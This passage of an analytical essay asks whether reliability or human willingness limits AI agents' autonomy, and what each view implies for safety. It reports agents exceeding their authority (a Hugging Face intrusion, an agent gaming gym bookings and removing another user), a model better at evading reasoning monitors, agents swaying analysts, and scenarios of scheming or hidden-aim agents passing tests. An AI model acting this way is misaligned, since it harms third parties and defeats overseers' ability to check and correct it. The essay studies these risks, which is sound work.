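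A brake of this kind depends on how soon somebody notices a problem. The Hugging Face intrusion ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, after Hugging Face had made the attack public. Under rules introduced in August, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A stop order now takes effect within 35 seconds, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of an OpenAI policy statement. The response to a serious alert should therefore take about an hour rather than a week, provided that the monitors detect the problem. OpenAI reports that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading the monitoring of its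 written reasoning.

OpenAI's changes since July have also restricted what agents can reach more than how much they do alone. It no longer connects the systems where it trains frontier models to the live internet. Once a model goes into internal use, though, staff can give it access to the internet and to the company's messages, code and infrastructure. OpenAI relies on alignment, technical limits and monitoring to prevent trouble. In Feng and colleagues' terms, it has reduced the agents' agency during training but left their autonomy at work largely intact.

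Most of this fits the capability view better than the willingness view. A model that goes beyond what its user authorised is unreliable, however clever it is. OpenAI let its agents resume work once it believed it had fixed the weaknesses, and the pauses lasted only days or weeks, even though some of the mistakes had harmed other organisations.

A new rule at Anthropic is harder to explain by a lack of capability. According to Tech Trenches, the company waits 14 days before using its newest leading model to make later ones more capable, though safety and security work may start at once. Anthropic is thus declining to delegate work that the model can probably do, without waiting for it to misbehave. But two weeks is short, Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work, and Amodei calls the rule an experiment. He wants the law to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90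 days, a longer delay that would not put Anthropic behind its American rivals.

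## Can capability and willingness be told apart as limits?

Anthropic waits 14 days before it lets a new model work on later ones. This looks like unwillingness, because the model can probably do the work. But a defender of the capability view could reply that nobody yet knows how reliable the model is, so the company is waiting for evidence of capability. No experiment can settle which description is right until the two sides agree on what "capability" and "willingness" mean.

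### When each view is true by definition

If capability includes being trustworthy and easy to check, every good reason for supervising an agent is a gap in its capability, so the capability view can't be false. The willingness view can't be false either if every refusal to delegate counts as unwillingness, even a refusal to let an agent that fails half the time handle money. Writers can easily switch from one meaning to the other. Tomašev and colleagues write that people may never choose to let fully autonomous agents make moral decisions. That predicts what people will permit, but the reason they give is that current agents are bad at such decisions.

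A survey of 203 developers who use coding agents shows how much the two meanings differ. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked what would make developers grant agents more autonomy, and 175 gave a usable answer. Two-thirds wanted agents to do the work more reliably. But 59% asked for at least one of three other things: seeing what the agent was doing and why, firm limits on what it could touch, or a way to undo its mistakes. If every answer fell under at least one of these four headings, 71 developers asked only for reliability, 60 only for the other things, and 44 for both.

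A developer who asks for a log of an agent's actions isn't refusing to delegate, but the log doesn't make the model more accurate either. If such requests count as capability limits, all 175 answers support the capability view, but if they count as willingness limits, 59% support the willingness view. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of over 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI, but that category also includes the burden of checking the output.

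Defining capability narrowly, as the ability to get a task done, causes the opposite problem. The Indian Express' *AI agents can do your tasks* describes an Australian who asked his OpenClaw agent to help him move up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent exploited flaws in the gym's software, booked classes weeks before booking opened and removed someone ahead of him from the list. It was clearly capable, but few people would want to give it more autonomy. *Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) gives a less dramatic example. Among agents that analyse satellite images for crisis response, it found that more capable agents were not significantly better at knowing when to decline to answer.

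We can test the disagreement by asking what change would make the airline stop reviewing its agent's refunds. If fewer errors would be enough, the limit is reliability. If only a change in the law, a contract or its managers' feelings would be enough, the limit is willingness. Changes to the set-up around the agent, such as cheaper checks or reversible refunds, fall in between. *READY or Not* (2026) draws a similar line between an agent's own performance and the reliability of the whole deployed system, which also depends on when and how well people step in.

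This middle category weakens both views. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study by Chen and colleagues in which people's limited understanding of an agent held back their willingness to automate even as the agent's capability rose. A better model wouldn't fix that, but the fix wouldn't take decades either, because a product team could add clearer explanations within months.

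### Three ways the limits could combine

Suppose the airline's agent could settle 60% of claims at an acceptable failure rate, and the airline would let even a flawless agent settle only 40%. If the agent can handle every claim it is allowed to settle, it settles 40%, and only the lower limit matters. If ability and permission are unrelated, the agent can handle about 60% of the permitted claims, so it settles about 24%, the product of the two limits. Real cases probably fall between these two extremes. Small claims tend to be both simple and permitted, but a large refund for a cancelled flight can be simpler than a small one that depends on a doctor's note.

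Alternatively, the airline may let the agent settle everything alone once its reliability is above a set mark, and nothing before then. In the earlier example the mark was 97.5%, and capping refunds lowered it to 87.5% by cutting the loss from a mistake to $200.

| How the limits combine | Claims the agent settles alone now | If the agent improves | If the airline relaxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lower limit binds | 40% | 40% (it could settle 80%) | 50% (the airline would permit 50%) |
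| The limits multiply | 24% | 32% (it could settle 80%) | 30% (the airline would permit 50%) |
| The agent must reach a pass mark | None (90% reliable, mark of 97.5%) | All (98% reliable) | All (mark of 87.5%) |

The pass mark is probably closest to what firms do, since many test an agent before release. *READY or Not* recommends a formal version, in which a firm decides when people should step in and then tests that policy on held-out cases.

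A pass mark makes it harder to say whether capability or willingness limits an agent's autonomy. At 90% reliability, either a better agent or the cap on refunds would end the checking, so the agent's errors and the airline's exposure to loss can both be said to hold it back. If most firms' pass marks lie between 97% and 99%, improving an agent from 90% to 95% will have little effect on how much they check, while improving it from 96% to 99% will lead most of them to stop checking. Firms could therefore look stubborn if agents gained no autonomy for several years, even if the firms were only waiting for reliability to improve.

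### How each limit moves the other

Good performance builds trust. *Assistant or Actor?* cites a meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues in which features of a system, such as its reliability, predicted people's trust better than features of the people or their surroundings. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which a robot's competence was the main reason they trusted it with tasks. But trust lags behind performance. *Assistant or Actor?* cites evidence that people carry expectations about an AI system from one task to another and revise them cautiously. An employee whose agent made mistakes in 2025 may still be checking the work of a much better one, so some of today's unwillingness is probably a response to older agents' mistakes.

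People also pull back when they see an agent go wrong. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* (2025) describes a study in which a simulated assistant asked for personal data. When it requested data it didn't need, the proportion of users who let it share data without asking fell from about 83% to 74%. Hearing about other people's problems seems to have less effect. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice often approved some type of agent action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. Heavy users may hear of more incidents and also approve more, but the association remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents.

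People can even trust agents more because they can't check the agents' work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers relied on agents more in unfamiliar areas, where they could not judge the work. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

Use also improves agents, just as early robotaxi trips produced the data for later ones. Customers who tried auto mode in Claude Code before August supplied some of the real sessions that Anthropic cited as evidence when it made the mode the default.

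Developers in turn build what they expect buyers to accept. Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, and its February study found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. If customers prefer agents that ask questions, developers will train agents to ask, and those agents will look less able to work alone.

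Better checking helps with both limits. An agent that can run tests corrects more of its own mistakes, and a person who can see the results has to take less on trust. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected an agent's changes line by line were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other types of risky action without close review.

Agents may also influence what people want to decide for themselves. According to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, Anthropic ran an experiment with 50 analysts in which those who had already stated a view changed it 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. Afterwards 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned where they came from. These were choices about statistics, and Anthropic had deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences. Still, a manager who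 asks an agent to help draft the firm's rules for agents could be swayed the same way.

These feedbacks make it hard to tell afterwards which limit moved first. If every ten points of extra autonomy bring enough trust and data to add five more, an initial gain of ten points grows to 20 (10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on), whether it came from a better model or a relaxed rule.

### Five comparisons that could separate them

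Proponents of either view rarely say what result would change their minds. According to a comment in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, Narayanan would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. OpenClaw is general enough, but it has emptied an owner's inbox, so it hardly works out of the box. The test also concerns how fast capability grows, and an assistant could pass it without anyone letting it act alone.

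These comparisons bear more directly on the question:

| Comparison | If reliability is the limit | If willingness is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| New and experienced users of the same model | Similar autonomy once both know how often it fails | Experienced users grant more, though it works no better for them |
| The same users before and after a model release | They grant more within weeks or months | The release date makes no difference |
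| The same model in sectors with different liability | Similar autonomy where errors and harm are similar | Less autonomy where the firm would take the blame |
| Claude Code before and after the August change of default | Many users switch back, or harm rises | Most users stay, and harm doesn't rise |
| Progress in AI models stops | Autonomy soon levels off | Autonomy keeps rising for years |

Anthropic found that experienced users approve fewer actions by hand, which seems to favour the willingness view, but the comparison didn't hold the model fixed. It covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic released new models between users' first and 750th sessions. In a study by Wu and colleagues, developers rated how independently agents worked in 11 kinds of task. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in their ratings, and differences between kinds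 of task for only 2.1%.

If reliability were the main limit on autonomy, we would expect agents to get more freedom on the tasks they do best, whoever is using them. The survey is therefore evidence that willingness matters more, but weak evidence, because many agents apply one permission setting to a whole session, which hides differences between tasks, and the developers used different agents on different projects. Usage logs also record only what people handed over, not what they were unwilling to hand over, a weakness The Indian Express raises about a study of Perplexity's Comet browser.

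The smooth growth of Claude Code's longest turns is evidence against an immediate response to each new model. But if people take weeks to learn what a model can do, and a new one arrives every few months, the gradual rises would blend together and look smooth. The published data also mixes old users with new ones. Anthropic could follow the same accounts through a release and compare them with accounts whose employers kept the older model for a while. Until it publishes such a comparison, the evidence leans slightly towards willingness.

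**Sectors with different liability.** Anthropic had Claude score groups of similar agent actions for risk and autonomy, from 1 to 10. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7. In the data-sharing study, 56% of users let the assistant share data freely for entertainment, but only 22% did for finance. The capability and willingness views both predict these differences, because mistakes with medical records or money do more harm.

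A fair test needs the same task and the same harm under different laws. Since 30 September, Italian law has made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation. A firm that runs one refund agent in Italy and in neighbouring countries could provide such a test, though the Italian rule is only about two months old. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's autonomy by inspecting the code that runs it, which would let researchers compare its autonomy across countries without testing its performance.

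Poquiz (2026), in *More than just plug and play*, found that better-managed British firms were more likely to adopt AI, but no more likely to adopt robots or specialised software. This suggests that organisations limit adoption, but well-managed firms may also get better work out of the same tool, and a firm that adopts AI may still supervise it closely.

The change of default comes closest to an experiment. Anthropic had opened auto mode to all Claude Code users on 10 July, so only the starting setting changed on 14 August. Enterprise and API customers kept the old default and could serve as a comparison group. Users who had been approving each action because they thought the agent unreliable could switch back with a keyboard shortcut.

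Anthropic didn't report how many did, or whether harm rose, in its October update to its August announcement. Anyone analysing the data will have to allow for a price change, because Anthropic stopped charging most of the affected customers for the automated check a week earlier. Users were also already becoming more permissive. The share who had written rules letting shell commands run without a prompt was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. By June, 62% of users had at some point switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, so most users probably stayed in auto mode. But some will have stayed because they never noticed the change, so staying doesn't show that a user became more willing to delegate.

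The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered Patel's claim that "diffusion is cope" by asking what would happen if nobody ever made another frontier model. He guessed that, given ten years to adapt to the models of February 2026, people would automate most white-collar tasks done on a computer. His guess implies that institutions would be the limit for a long time.

Nobody has run the experiment of freezing AI models and watching whether people delegate more to them, and OpenAI's 11-day pause was too short to be informative. Credit scoring is a partial precedent, because its use was still spreading decades after lenders had workable formulas. But lenders also gained better data in that time, so the technology wasn't frozen. AI companies could run a small version of this experiment by following customers who keep using one model after its successor comes out. If those customers let it do more in the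 twelfth month than in the second, better models can't explain the change.

### One task, or the whole economy

An organisation can separate the two limits fairly well for one task at one time. The airline could keep its agent's version fixed, randomly send 10,000 similar claims to review or straight to payment, and count the wrong refunds. If the agent were right 96% of the time, a $20 check would save $32 a claim on the earlier figures, and reliability would be the limit. At 99%, the check would save only $8. An airline that kept checking would then be paying a net $12 a claim for something other than fewer errors, such as evidence for a court or the comfort of having the final say, and that $12 would measure its unwillingness to delegate.

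Even this trial could mislead the airline. It would probably miss a million-dollar error that happens once in 40,000 claims, and passengers might not try to trick the agent until they learned that nobody was checking. The airline could reasonably keep some checks for those reasons.

Capability and willingness are harder to tell apart over years and across the whole economy because conditions keep changing. Developers release a new model to most customers at about the same time, so few groups without it are left for comparison. People also hand over different work as agents improve, and insurers and legislators respond to what agents have done.

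Suppose a firm won't stop checking its agent's work until the agent is 99.5% reliable, and the agent reaches only 95%. Five years later the agent is at 99%, and the firm has lowered its requirement to 98.5%, partly because the agent has done well, so it stops checking. Neither change would have been enough alone, so there is no correct way to say how much of the new autonomy came from each.

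## How does each view change forecasts about AI safety?

Nobody can say exactly how much of an agent's autonomy comes from better models and how much from looser rules, but anyone forecasting accidents has to guess whether capability or human willingness to delegate will be the next limit. That guess changes the answers to at least five questions.

| What to forecast | If reliability is the limit | If willingness is the limit |
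|---|---|---|
| When agents commonly work for days unsupervised | Soon after they can do it dependably | Years later, and at different times in different industries |
| How sudden the change is | Steady, as models improve | Slow, with jumps when a rule or habit gives way |
| How many small accidents come first | Many, because people use agents near the edge of their ability | Few, because agents get work well within their ability |
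| Where serious risk appears first | Among customers almost as soon as inside AI companies | Inside AI companies, if they are less cautious than customers |
| Which safety measures matter most | Checks on agents' aims, because people's caution will fade | Limits that people relax in steps, and oversight of AI companies |

Each column assumes that one limit does all the work.

### A gap that keeps growing

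Suppose that feasible and granted autonomy both start at one hour of skilled human work, and that feasible autonomy doubles every four months, roughly as METR's time horizons have, while granted autonomy doubles every eight. After *t* months they are 2^(*t*/4) and 2^(*t*/8) hours. The ratio between them is also 2^(*t*/8), so the gap keeps widening.

| Months | Feasible autonomy | Granted autonomy | Jump if the restraint ended |
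|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 hours | 2.8 hours | 2.8-fold |
| 24 | 64 hours | 8 hours | 8-fold |
| 36 | 512 hours | 23 hours | 23-fold |

The restraint lowers risk while it lasts. At 24 months, an agent that goes wrong can do at most eight hours' worth of work before somebody checks it, instead of 64. But if the restraint ended that day, granted autonomy would immediately rise as much as it had in the previous two years. Most of the longer tasks would go well, since feasible autonomy is defined by an acceptable failure rate. However, the 64-hour figure would come from tests, while the firms' own experience, logs and insurance would all be based on agents that worked for a day at most.

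Thousands of firms decide separately how much to delegate to AI agents, so their restraint will usually ease over months or years. A sudden jump in delegation requires a change that affects many firms at once, such as a court ruling, new terms from an insurer or a change to a vendor's default setting, like the one Anthropic made in August.

Models might also stop improving. Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* includes a scenario in which firms need years to customise AI, review its security and train staff, while investors lose interest in ever-larger projects. If feasible autonomy stopped growing after 24 months, at 64 hours, granted autonomy would catch up at 48 months without a jump, giving everyone two extra years to prepare. Restraint by users therefore helps most if AI progress stalls, and leads to the most trouble later if progress continues.

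### When agents will work for days

The same arithmetic gives rough dates. Press reports of METR's latest results suggest that the best models complete tasks that take a person a working week about half the time. If the 50% horizon is still five times the 80% horizon, METR's straight-line assumption puts the horizon at 97.5%, the success rate at which the airline could stop checking refunds, at only about 34 minutes. At one doubling every four months, agents would reach 97.5% on two-day tasks in mid-2028. If granted autonomy also started at 34 minutes but doubled every eight months, firms would not allow two-day tasks until early 2030.

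A user who accepts a success rate of 80% could leave an agent alone for two days by the spring of 2027. The success rate people require therefore matters about as much as which view is right, and if people delegate too readily, multi-day agents could become common before they are dependable. All these dates assume work as well defined as METR's tasks.

Members of the two leading camps in this debate disagree about much else, but they accept that dependable agents may still be years away. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, who come from both camps, wrote that none of them would be very surprised if AI systems still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They also thought AI might still be unfit for work that needs high assurance.

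### Fewer warnings, and the wrong ones

Small accidents can warn people of large ones only if agents are already doing the kind of work in which the large ones could happen. Suppose agents fail on 2.5% of 64-hour tasks. On METR's assumption, with the same ratio of five, they would fail on about 0.4% of eight-hour tasks. Firms that kept their agents to a day's work would therefore have fewer failures per task to learn from, and would never see those that arise only in longer tasks. Summer Yue's trial on a small inbox had the same weakness.

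Even if willingness is the limit, there can be warnings before a disaster, and so far the least cautious people have supplied them for everyone else. Yue and Jason Lemkin lost control of their agents while many large firms still kept theirs under tight limits, and Replit changed its product after Lemkin's loss.

IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview by the Institute for Security and Technology with researchers on loss of control, also expects trouble to build gradually and then suddenly become acute. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a more worrying version, in which small disruptions weaken society until one critical event triggers a catastrophe. In that case, small accidents do damage as well as giving warning, as the hijacked Cline update arguably did.

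### Inside AI companies first

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known scenario in which AI companies delegate before anyone else. Its fictional leading company, OpenBrain, decides in January 2027 to use its newest model for AI research instead of releasing it. By March it runs 200,000 copies of the next model, and customers get a cheaper, weaker version in July. People need several days to check what the model does in one day, so an older model helps with most of the monitoring. In September the company has a model that schemes against it. Training had rewarded claims that looked honest, and could not distinguish them from claims that were honest outside a narrow range of checkable work.

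OpenBrain gains a great deal from speed and needs nobody else's permission to use its own model, so customers' caution doesn't slow it down. In the numerical example, an AI company could be giving its agents 64-hour tasks while its customers allowed only eight-hour tasks, and the customers would have little idea what the longer tasks were like.

One reply is that real AI companies have paused work and withdrawn access this year, though mostly after something went wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor make a more basic objection in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, arguing that risks come mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it. The Hugging Face intrusion seems to count against them, since it happened during OpenAI's own tests. They could answer that OpenAI had in effect deployed the agents by giving them tools and a way to reach the internet. This is fair, but rules often treat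 a model as deployed only when customers get it. In *AI 2027*, Britain's AI Security Institute never sees the dangerous model because its agreement with OpenBrain covers only external deployment.

Forecasts from the scenario's authors have moved later. In an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when work on it began. The joint essay in Asterisk gives three of the authors' later medians for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, faster and more cheaply, as 2030, 2033 and 2035. The scenario also suggested that by March 2027 agents might manage tasks that take people years, at an 80% success rate. Reaching that from a horizon of about a day would take at least eight more doublings.

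The scenario's account of who delegates first has been more accurate than its dates. Anthropic estimates that Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI research, and people at both companies are debating whether to keep future models in-house. These are steps toward what the scenario describes.

### An agent that passes every test

Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to keep AI under control out of self-interest. They expect firms to audit and monitor agents, restrict their access, install automatic shut-offs and make actions reversible, and they predict that a growing share of human work will consist of such control. They don't rely on human review of every action, which they think will become a formality or lose out to a less safe competitor. They think regulation should help but market forces will matter more, because "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business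 sense."

Their main evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and leads the industry, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise shut down, partly because of safety failures. As a counterexample, they note that social media companies faced much less pressure because it is hard to show that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm.

An airline would soon fix an AI agent that paid out too much in refunds, because the errors would cost it money. But if the agent wrongly refused claims, the airline would save money, and most passengers would never learn that they had been owed a refund.

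An agent that performs well but has different aims from its user is a harder case for their argument. Suppose training rewarded refund decisions that auditors approved. An agent could learn to aim at approval rather than fairness. Because the two nearly always call for the same decision, it might behave differently only once it could influence the auditors.

Testing can't distinguish this agent from a good one. Suppose that, before any tests, the airline sees an 80% chance that its agent is unreliable, a 19% chance that it is reliable with the right aims, and a 1% chance that it is reliable with the wrong aims. If the agent then passes enough tests to rule out unreliability, the chance that it is reliable with the wrong aims rises from 1% to 5%, because the two remaining possibilities were equally likely to pass and their odds stay at 19 to 1. A firm that grants autonomy based on reliability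 would give this agent as much autonomy as a good one.

The percentages are invented, and nobody has shown that agents on the market have hidden aims of this kind. But companies can't assume that good behaviour in tests will continue afterwards. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned in February that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

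Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an agent must perform well on minor tasks before people trust it with major ones. A robot that broke traffic laws because someone asked it to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible" would be taken out of service. This argument is convincing for clumsy agents but much less so for deceptive ones. They call deception an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a model's internals, use AI to detect deception and add further defences.

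Their best point is that limits on access work whatever an agent's aims are. An agent that can pay out only $5,000 a day can't steal more than that through refunds, even if it fools every auditor. But the market's demand for reliability won't keep such limits in place, because a firm has no commercial reason to restrict an agent with a perfect record. People have to keep withholding access from an agent that seems to deserve it. Of the reliability brake and the willingness brake, only the second gives any protection against this danger, and only if people restrict what the agent can reach. Approval prompts would add little, judging by how rarely Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands.

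*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), an online reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that AI companies in a race will tolerate errors to move faster, that a single failure could cause a disaster, and that people already use AI for consequential decisions, including in the American armed forces. The military example doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because they excluded military AI from their analysis. The first objection is stronger, since AI companies gain from speed in a way that an airline's refund desk does not. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people can control AI without solving alignment, the problem of giving it the right aims.

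The two sides have since moved closer. In a joint essay, they advise treating every AI system as possibly misaligned and not giving it enough power to cause a catastrophe. They also oppose letting current AI run critical systems, such as data centres or nuclear weapons, on its own. They still disagree about whether outside controls would hold against AI much more capable than people.

Neither slow adoption nor unreliability does much to limit criminals. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026 that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for slow organisations to adopt AI. Attackers don't need reliable agents either, because someone who can try a hundred times can use an agent that fails 99 of them. Misuse therefore depends on capability, which is well ahead of both feasible and granted autonomy.

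### Whether restraint will last

Competition could wear down people's restraint in delegating to AI before any sudden change. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that firms that keep strict human oversight will lose to firms that hand control to AI. Companies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI replaces those contributions, they will have less reason to serve people, even if each AI system does what its owner asked. People could lose influence over the economy without any accidents, even while it looked healthy.

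How fast competition shifts a market away from cautious firms depends on how much caution slows their growth. Suppose cautious firms have 90% of a market and their rivals grow 20% a year faster. The rivals will catch up in about 12 years, or about 45 if they grow only 5% faster. Most restraint will probably disappear earlier, when cautious firms copy their rivals. The software firm that He and colleagues studied cut back human review without any competitor driving it out of business.

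In the numerical example, if competition made granted autonomy double every five months instead of every eight, it would reach about 28 hours at 24 months. Risk would be higher along the way, but the remaining jump would be only a little over twofold. A gradual loss of restraint is therefore less sudden than the overhang case and would let people learn from accidents, but it may be harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to stop investing in human skills that they think AI will replace. An airline that stopped training refund clerks would have few people able to check claims if it later wanted to bring back review.

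Narayanan and Kapoor have a good reply from history. Races to the bottom on safety were common in meatpacking, mining, steamboats and early aviation, and they ended when regulators made companies bear the cost of accidents. Kulveit and colleagues accept that laws could require human oversight, but they expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because firms will try harder to get round a limit the more it costs, and countries that impose it alone may fall behind. They also expect AI companies to use their wealth to influence the rules. *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, argues that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI alongside a gradual loss of human power.

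Events this year support both sides. Firms in VentureBeat's surveys became more cautious between July and August, even though competition should have discouraged caution. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the strongest rivals, kept most of their pauses to a few weeks.

### What to do in each case

If reliability determines how quickly agents gain autonomy, firms will drop their checks about as fast as agents stop making visible mistakes. The most valuable safety work will then be methods that reveal an agent's aims without relying on its track record, such as examining a model's internals or testing it in situations it can't recognise as tests.

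If willingness determines how fast autonomy grows, firms have time to remove their limits in stages. At 24 months in the example, a firm could raise its limit from 8 hours to 16, then 32, then 64, and require 120 tasks in a row without a failure at each stage, as in the earlier calculation for pilots. The agent would do 13,440 hours' worth of work. If checking takes a fifth as long as doing, people would spend about 2,700 hours checking, or roughly a year and a half of one person's time. Several firms could share the checking and the results. These trials would find ordinary failures on long tasks but not hidden aims, so the firm should keep its limits on access even after the agent passes.

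Slowing the development of models would help in both cases. If feasible autonomy also began to double every eight months, the gap in the example would stay at eightfold instead of reaching 23-fold a year later. This is an argument for the legal limits on speed that Amodei wants. Kapoor and Narayanan are wary of what they call extraordinary interventions, which restrict companies because of harms that haven't happened yet. They prefer to invest in society's ability to withstand such harms, and they regard voluntary tests before release as a relatively mild intervention.

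Tests before release come too late if AI companies delegate to their own agents first. In that case, developers would have to report what their agents do internally, including how long they work unsupervised and what they can access. Both camps in the joint essay support more transparency, independent audits during training and protection for whistleblowers, and both think that rapid, secret progress in AI would be dangerous. To track delegation outside AI companies, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much money AI spends without supervision and what share of major corporate decisions it makes. Those figures would show whether the autonomy granted to AI was increasing gradually or suddenly. They would also be more useful to insurers and regulators than time horizons, which measure only what agents could do.
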